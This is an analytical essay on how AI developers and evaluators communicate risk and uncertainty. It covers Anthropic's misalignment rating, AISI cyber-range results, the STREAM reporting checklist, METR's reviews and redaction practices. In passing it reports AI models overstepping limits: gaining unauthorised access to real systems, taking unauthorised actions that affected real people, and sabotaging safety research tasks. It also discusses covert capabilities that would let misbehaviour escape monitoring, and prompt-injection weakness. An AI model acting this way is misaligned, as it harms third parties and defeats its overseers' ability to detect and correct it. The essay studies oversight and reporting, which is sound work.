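The June entries show how little information the words carry. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. Somebody would probably have caught the error sooner if the word had had a number beside it. Five days later, Anthropic rated Sonnet 5 "very low" while noting that its risk was higher than its predecessors', so the risk had risen without the word changing. On July 24, Anthropic still described Fable 5's risk as very low.

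The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out three weeks later with the rating of "low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through that edition's definitions one by one, including those of "misalignment", "pervasive" and "severe", but his account includes no definition of "low" or "very low".

The ratings also don't all cover the same risks. In February the category included innocent mistakes that a model might make in a high-stakes setting. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it no longer did. The rating went up while the category got narrower, so treating the two ratings as a trend means comparing different risks from different models.

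### Why the rating moved

In August, Anthropic defined risk as expected catastrophic harm, which combines how probable the harm is with how bad it would be. As Mowshowitz explains, the company split misalignment into types and gave each type three factors:

Risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic described these factors in words. For example, it called severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely" and said that catastrophic harm from it was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can't multiply these phrases together, so they have to trust the company's judgment of the combined risk.

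According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that these claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Anthropic gave the same reason in September and linked the uncertainty to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the two sets of events behind those disclosures. On July 30 the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A misconfigured test environment had connected the models to the internet. On August 4 the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, had also taken unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these actions occurred in nine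 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

As direct evidence of catastrophic sabotage, the July incidents are fairly weak, since the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. They are much stronger evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that it found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while they were collecting transcripts for METR. (A wider search, starting from about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.)

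Anthropic's whole argument depends on noticing misbehaviour. Its leading claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If a model could hide its misbehaviour well, a record of little observed misbehaviour would be poor evidence of safety. So "increased uncertainty" seems a fair description of what the company had learned.

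Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the claims, agrees that doubt about the argument was enough to justify "low". He also points out that the rating could hardly have been lower, because Anthropic rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model, as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If both uses of "low" mean the same thing, this would have ruled out "very low" even without the incidents.

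### What the press made of one word

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* accurately attributed the new rating to the cybersecurity incidents but left out that Anthropic's arguments still supported a rating of "very low". Readers would naturally conclude that the company had found its models more dangerous, when it had mainly become less sure of its own reasoning.

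SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) made the same omission and described the category as covering "smaller hazards". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) then repeated that description. But Anthropic had written in February that the category's potential impact was nearly as big as that of the other catastrophic risks it prioritises.

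An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), also wrongly stated that Anthropic would not release Model 2 because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. The summary took two facts from the same report and presented one as the cause of the other.

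Journalists covered another finding in the same report better. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and separately said that it was less confident in this assessment than before because its tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Axios, SiliconANGLE and a story carried by Webull all reported the reduced confidence. Three articles are weak evidence, but they suggest that reporters will include a doubt when it has its own quotable sentence.

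The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* complained that most coverage had led with the misalignment rating instead of what it considered the most serious disclosure, an 11-month gap in the safeguards against biological weapons. A one-word change in a rating is easy to report even when readers can't tell what the word means.

### A first rewrite, and the case against it

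The cheapest improvement would use a format that Anthropic already had. In February it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The August rating for misalignment could have followed that pattern:

"Very low risk, as in February, but with greater uncertainty after recent incidents."

A reader would learn from this sentence that the company's central estimate had not changed but the support for it had weakened. The sentence is also short enough for a headline. It would be misleading, however, if greater doubt had raised the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and that possibility is the best defence of Anthropic's use of a single word.

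Suppose a team's safety argument implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the argument is unsound, the team thinks the chance is 5%. It starts out 90% sure that the argument is sound, so its overall probability is the weighted average:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Then some incidents reduce its trust in the argument to 70%:

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%

The argument is the same as before and still implies 0.1%, but the probability of a catastrophe has risen from about 1 in 170 to about 1 in 64. A team that kept reporting 0.1% with "low confidence" would leave out most of the risk.

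The IPCC similarly lowered its greenhouse gas finding to "likely". Dethier's rule also supports changing the probability here, because evidence that monitoring misses things suggests a reassuring estimate is too low.

This defence has limits, because being less certain does not always justify a higher risk estimate. Doubt raises this estimate because 0.1% is so close to zero that the true figure could be much further above it than below. A team that had estimated a 60% chance of some harm might well lower the figure if it lost trust in its reasoning.

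The calculation also depends mostly on the number with the least evidence behind it. In the second average, 96% of the total comes from the case where the argument is unsound. If the team improved its argument until it implied a chance of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the total would fall only from 1.57% to 1.51%. To change the total much, the team would have to become more certain that the argument is sound or learn more about what would happen if it isn't.

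It is also unclear whether Anthropic was making this kind of estimate, because "low" could describe either an estimate or a precautionary classification. Mowshowitz gives the company's reason as "an abundance of caution", which sounds like a precautionary classification. In that case the right wording would be "we are treating the risk as low". But in September the company wrote that it "now" assessed the risk as "low rather than very low", which sounds like a revised estimate.

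### The rating on two scales

A better rewrite has to include doubt about the argument in the probability and use the confidence level only for the quality of the inputs. Otherwise it either omits that doubt or counts it twice.

The inputs should be ranges. In the example, suppose the team puts the chance that its argument is unsound between 20% and 40%, and the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound between 2% and 10%. The total chance of catastrophe is then between about 0.5% and 4%.

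For the confidence level, the evidence and agreement grid adapted earlier for AI gives "low" at most. Anthropic has several kinds of evidence, but they share a serious weakness, because covert capabilities would undermine most of them at once. That makes the evidence limited. Agreement can't be better than medium, because outsiders have seen only part of the material. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument for METR, they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. (In May, METR (2026) had found that a different section of the February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low".)

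With the invented figures, the August finding might read:

"We estimate a 0.5–4% chance that misaligned actions by our current models will contribute significantly to a catastrophe within a year, with our present safeguards in place. If our main argument is sound, the chance is about 0.1%, as it was in February. Recent incidents have made us less sure of that argument."

"We have low confidence in this estimate. It depends mostly on what would happen if our argument failed, and we have little evidence about that."

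This tells readers what changed between February and August. It also lets critics dispute a particular number, for example by arguing that 10% is too low for a model that has escaped notice. And it shows that the estimate would fall again with better evidence that monitoring catches misbehaviour, even if the models stayed the same.

The rewrite is much longer than one word, and a newspaper would probably lead with the 4%. That may matter less than it seems, since many readers already take "low risk" to mean at least 4%. Anthropic raised a harder objection in 2025 when it said its staff couldn't agree on a precise probability. But they wouldn't need to agree, because the company could collect individual estimates and publish the spread, as the forecasting surveys did.

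Plenty remains a matter of judgement. Nobody can measure the chance that a safety argument is unsound, and "sound" and "unsound" are a crude division, since an argument can be wrong in one part and still mostly hold. The event is hard to check as well, because people might argue for years over whether a model's action "contributed significantly" to a disaster. If Anthropic thinks that any figure would be a guess, it could publish this instead:

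"Our arguments still support a rating of very low, but we trust them less than we did in February, so we are treating the risk as low. We have not estimated a probability."

### Twelve successes in twelve runs

The AI Security Institute's finding needs a different kind of rewrite because the measurement is clear but hard to apply to anything else.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators can test attacks safely. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, without human help. In April, the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

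EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model used for comparison, failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the task easier. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The article concludes that the result is a big jump in ability but doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

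The method used earlier for 20 straight failures also works for straight successes. It gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate and 76% for GPT-6 Astra's, based on its 11 completed runs. Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's bound to 66%, which is a good reason to report the number of both completed and attempted runs.

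These bounds apply only to the Zero Energy network. As with Qiu's software tasks from a single code repository, repeated runs on one network can't show how much networks differ. Another hundred successes would push the lower bound close to 100%, but the evaluators would still have tested only one network.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the approximate time of the quickest run, which Thesis9 gives as 5 hours 18 minutes. A reader could easily take that time as typical. The summary beneath the headline does mention that the safeguards were off.

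### One statement for the test and another for real networks

Each condition of the test affects what the result can show about a real attack.

| Condition in the test | Probable effect on the success rate, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Higher than for users of the public version, but about the same for an attacker who has got around the safeguards |
| No security team watching | Higher than against a company that monitors its network, but not against one that doesn't |
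| Extra access from a setup error | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| A single simulated network | Could be higher or lower |

The extra access is the most awkward of these because it was an accident, so it doesn't match any situation the evaluators meant to study. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are somewhat reassuring, because if that model had the same head start, the error alone wasn't enough to make the range easy.

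The institute could report the test like this:

"GPT-6.2 Astra compromised our hardest simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs (95% lower bound 78%). GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. The models worked without human help and found routes we had not planted. Their cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start."

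This needs no confidence level, because it describes what happened and gives the sampling error. The statement about real networks does need one:

"We have not estimated how often these models would succeed against real companies. We have high confidence that they would succeed less often against a similar network if the models' safeguards were on, a security team was watching and the models had no extra access, because each of those changes makes an attack harder. We can't say how much less often. Our evidence on real networks is limited because we tested only one simulated network."

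The second statement follows the IPCC's practice for cases where authors know the direction of an effect but not its size.

Putting the conditions next to the score makes it harder for a reporter to quote one without the other. It also keeps the word "likely" out of a finding that doesn't support it. But some readers may find the two statements too reassuring. They may treat the ways the test was easier than real life as reasons to ignore the result, even though some real companies also have nobody monitoring their networks. The evaluators could add one sentence to prevent this reading: "A company without active monitoring should not assume that it is safer than our test network."

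An organisation's security staff would still want to know their own chances, which neither statement gives. To estimate them, they have to judge how closely their network resembles Zero Energy and how easily an attacker could get a model without safeguards. According to Constantin, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. This advice is sensible even without an estimate, because the trend since April is clear and a review of defences costs little compared with a successful attack.

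The evaluators can resolve some of the remaining uncertainty by testing. They could correct the setup error and repeat the 12 runs, then add a security team, then build several networks that differ in size and design. Each step would replace a judgement in the second statement with a measurement. The evaluators would need these measurements before they could justify a likelihood for real networks.

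## Publish the reasoning and let others check it

A developer has to publish its reasoning along with its findings, because readers can't tell from a short finding whether the reasoning behind it is any good. "We have low confidence in this estimate" might come from seven specialists who argued for a day or from one manager in a hurry. If the developer can't publish its reasoning, it should show it to an independent reviewer who can say whether it supports the conclusion.

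### A traceable account for an AI finding

IPCC authors write a traceable account of how they got from the evidence to each rating. An AI team can do the same in about a page per finding. For the invented trial of 60 people, the account might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | We think it unlikely (20–45%) that a trial of 500 people would find at least a doubling. Our confidence in this estimate is low. |
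| Evidence used | The results for all 60 participants, and two experts' marks for each plan. |
| Evidence left out | A pilot with 8 people, because they used an older version of the model. Two of the 4 with the model succeeded, and none of the 4 without it did. |
| Who judged | Five staff and two outside virologists. Each wrote down an estimate before the group met. The estimates ran from 15% to 60%, with a median of 30%. |
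| Who disagreed | One virologist stayed at 60%, because the experts had failed three plans from the model group for errors that a novice could probably fix. |
| What would change the rating | A trial with 250 people in each group, a new version of the model, or a second marking that passes the three disputed plans. |

Developers will be most tempted to skip the third row. Readers can't ask about a pilot they have never heard of. The pilot here was tiny, and the team had a fair reason to exclude it, but its results suggested that the model helped more than the main trial indicated.

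The dissenter's reason is more useful than the fact of the dissent, because a critic who reads it knows which plans to ask about. If the three disputed plans had passed, 10 of 30 people with the model would have succeeded, double the 5 of 30 without it.

The team should write the account of its reasoning when it makes the judgement. Some IPCC teams chose their uncertainty terms after they had written the text, and a team that writes its account that late will tend to defend whatever rating it has already written down.

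### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is a checklist for reporting question-set tests in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 items, but some are alternatives (one set for human markers, another for automated ones), so at most about 23 apply to a typical test.

Most of the items describe the test itself, such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards that were on and the scores of human experts. One item covers statistical uncertainty. It asks for a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and the number of runs. The last group of items is about how the developer got from the results to its conclusion:

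- What did the developer conclude about the model's capability or risk, and which results support that?
- What would have shown the conclusion to be false, and did the developer write this down before testing?
- How well does the developer expect models to do in the near future?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before release?
- Did anyone notably disagree about what the results meant?

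The question about time matters because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, teams often test and write under intense commercial pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. A reader would reasonably trust a judgement more if it took three weeks rather than three days.

STREAM rates the reporting of a test, not its quality, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get the top score. This flaw is less serious than it sounds, because readers could see from the description that the test was poor.

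### How three reports from 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM did. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled their differences with the third author. The companies' safety teams could comment before the scores were final.

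The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The companies left out different information. All three used versions of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and no confidence intervals. If each company had copied the best practice of the other two, 16 of the 23 items would have been at least partly met.

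No report met the other seven. None included an example question or full details of elicitation, and none stated concretely what would have disproved its conclusions about capability. The last omission matters most for communicating uncertainty, because readers can't tell how firm a conclusion is without knowing what would overturn it.

A missing detail can also hide a real change. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which had developed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, where a model has to find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but readers also needed an explanation of what the easier format might hide.

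These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published too little to score, so the industry as a whole was doing worse.

### The institutes' guidance and a later audit

Government AI institutes have since published their own advice. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, which links these institutes internationally, asks every evaluator to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system tested, the limits on interpretation and any conflict of interest. It also asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

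The network's advice applies to more kinds of test than STREAM does, but it is weaker on how evaluators should report their judgement. It doesn't include reporting dissent or stating what would change the evaluators' conclusion. A developer could therefore follow all the advice without explaining how it got from 83% to "low risk".

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 audit from the Norwegian research institute, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on private test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Neither checklist would necessarily catch this problem, which the audit found across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than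 its rivals about comparisons with other models and about test material in its training data.

Simula's sharper criticism is that the card gave two worrying results little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. The card reported that, in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reported weaker resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic had disclosed both results, so it would have received credit on a checklist, but someone who read only the summary would have missed them.

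### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

A reviewer has to judge whether an argument holds, because a checklist can only confirm that the report includes one. The clearest published example of such a review is METR's assessment of one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That part covered the risk that a model could automate research and so speed up the development of something catastrophic. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was not close to fully automating the work of AI researchers, which Anthropic treated as an early indicator for other fields.

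Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in how Anthropic used the survey.

The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have got the most reassuring result possible.

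Five of the 16 participants at first chose something higher. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the eleven whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five never answered directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

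The survey also opened by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people towards low answers. METR also doubted, based on its own trials with programmers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

METR's broadest objection, which would have applied even to a perfect survey, was that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. If a model ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of the research, that would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously.

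METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible account of it automating a scientific field. Anthropic couldn't have relied on those months of use when it released the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

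METR could say all this clearly because it scored each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. A single overall grade of "agree" would have hidden the bad survey, and one of "disagree" would have suggested that the model was dangerous.

The review led to some changes in wording. METR published one version that assessed the report as it stood in late April 2026, and another that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections it had led METR to expect, by disclosing the missing answer and saying that the survey had assumed only "modest" tool improvements. METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one from the second version, but kept its verdict that the evidence was inadequate. For future surveys, it recommended more participants, neutral wording and either a "<1%" option or a free choice of percentage.

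METR's review was closer to a referee's report than to an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "audit" for work that verifies a company's claims through deep access to private information. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It didn't do so and made no redactions, but readers had to take METR's word for that.

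### Details that would help an attacker

Some evidence shouldn't be public at all. A full account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model would also be a set of instructions. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three groups:

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations |
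| Trusted specialists and governments | The full attack scenario, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and elicitation techniques |
| The developer and others directly responsible for safeguards | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private question sets |

The second row is a problem for traceable accounts, because they are meant to include the detailed interpretation of results. Usually a writer can report what the experts concluded without the sensitive details. "Two of five biologists thought the plan would fail at the purification step" may be too specific, but "two of five biologists thought the plan would fail, for reasons we have shared with an outside assessor" shows the split without helping an attacker.

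Experts disagreed about how openly to report elicitation techniques, though many wanted them made public. The Forum's compromise is to publish how much effort went into elicitation, such as the hours spent, and keep the methods private. That is often enough to judge whether a model's failure on an evaluation is good evidence that it lacks the capability.

Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* an ability. This seems right, because such claims are the most likely to reassure people falsely, and publishing a test the model failed usually helps an attacker less than publishing one it passed.

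Even a heavily cut public version can include the finding, the number of people or tasks, the interval, the confidence level, the main objection and the kind of evidence withheld. It should also specify who has seen the withheld evidence and whether that evidence changes the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that an independent body receive the sensitive details and that the report include a statement from it. METR put such a statement at the top of its Frontier Risk Report, telling readers that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

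### When developers control the redactions

Developers also withhold information that would help competitors, and a company that can remove material from an evaluator's report for commercial reasons might also remove material that embarrasses it. METR's November 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic shows how much can remain after redaction and what is lost.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can see from these figures that the choice of analysis matters at least as much as sampling error.

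But nobody outside can check them. When a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off. The reason is serious, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the refusal leaves a legislature relying on METR's word.

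Withholding a doubt is much harder to justify. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was its threshold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

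The public sentence matched the central estimate but made a close result look clear. "Probably just under 2, though possibly over" would have revealed almost nothing more to a competitor about Anthropic's research methods. Whatever else a developer removes, it should leave in the uncertainty, especially when the result is near a threshold.

Evaluators have begun to set terms for publishing their findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions only for a fixed period and only to protect a short list of interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators would also be free to report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. SecureBio does not let developers redact results for being unfavourable, and it states in its reports whether any redaction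 materially affects the conclusions.

Developers have accepted some of this. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's spring review but can't block METR's conclusions under the terms announced in October. In their pilot, OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a term that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential.

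Those limits soon drew criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, readers of Apollo's eventual report will know to check how much it covers because the terms were public.

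### What the law requires

As enacted in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

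Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The Act doesn't require an interval, a confidence level or a probability. It also doesn't specify whether an accurate sentence becomes misleading when the developer leaves out a doubt it has recorded privately. A traceable account written at the time would help an honest developer show what it knew and why its wording was reasonable.

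The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI says more about uncertainty. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or words, and to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments. They send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model, explains uncertainties and assumptions about its use, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

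The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. None of the three companies in the STREAM audit met a similar item. However, the code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may never see those conditions. Separately, the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

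Neither set of rules would stop a company from calling a risk "low" without defining the word.

### Scoring past statements

Over time, a developer can also show whether others should trust its probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. To check this, the developer needs a list of past forecasts, each with an event, a date and a probability, such as "There is a 90% chance that our next model will score above 80% on this test by June."

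Suppose it made 60 such statements last year:

| Stated chance | Statements | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Chance could easily explain the results in the first two rows, but not the third. If the events in the third row really had a 90% chance and were independent, 14 or fewer of the 20 would come true only about 1% of the time, so this developer is overconfident when it is nearly sure.

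The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. For the developer's 20 forecasts at 90%, of which 14 came true, the score is (14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.25, the same as if the developer had said 50% every time. Saying 70% every time would have scored 0.21. The developer should now lower its 90% forecasts or find out what the six failures had in common. If all six concerned the same model, they may come from a single mistake.

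A developer that picks its own questions can fill the list with easy ones, so an outside group should choose at least some of them and hold the answers until the date arrives. There is a rougher check for confidence levels. If later tests overturn "high confidence" findings as often as "low confidence" ones, the ratings don't show which findings are more reliable.

Scoring forecasts this way doesn't work for catastrophes, because they are too rare. A company that put the chance at zero every year would have a perfect Brier score until the year of the disaster, so the method would reward complacency. A single catastrophe would favour an estimate of 1 in 1,000 over one of 1 in 100,000 by a hundred to one, but that evidence would come too late to be much use in deciding whether to release the model.
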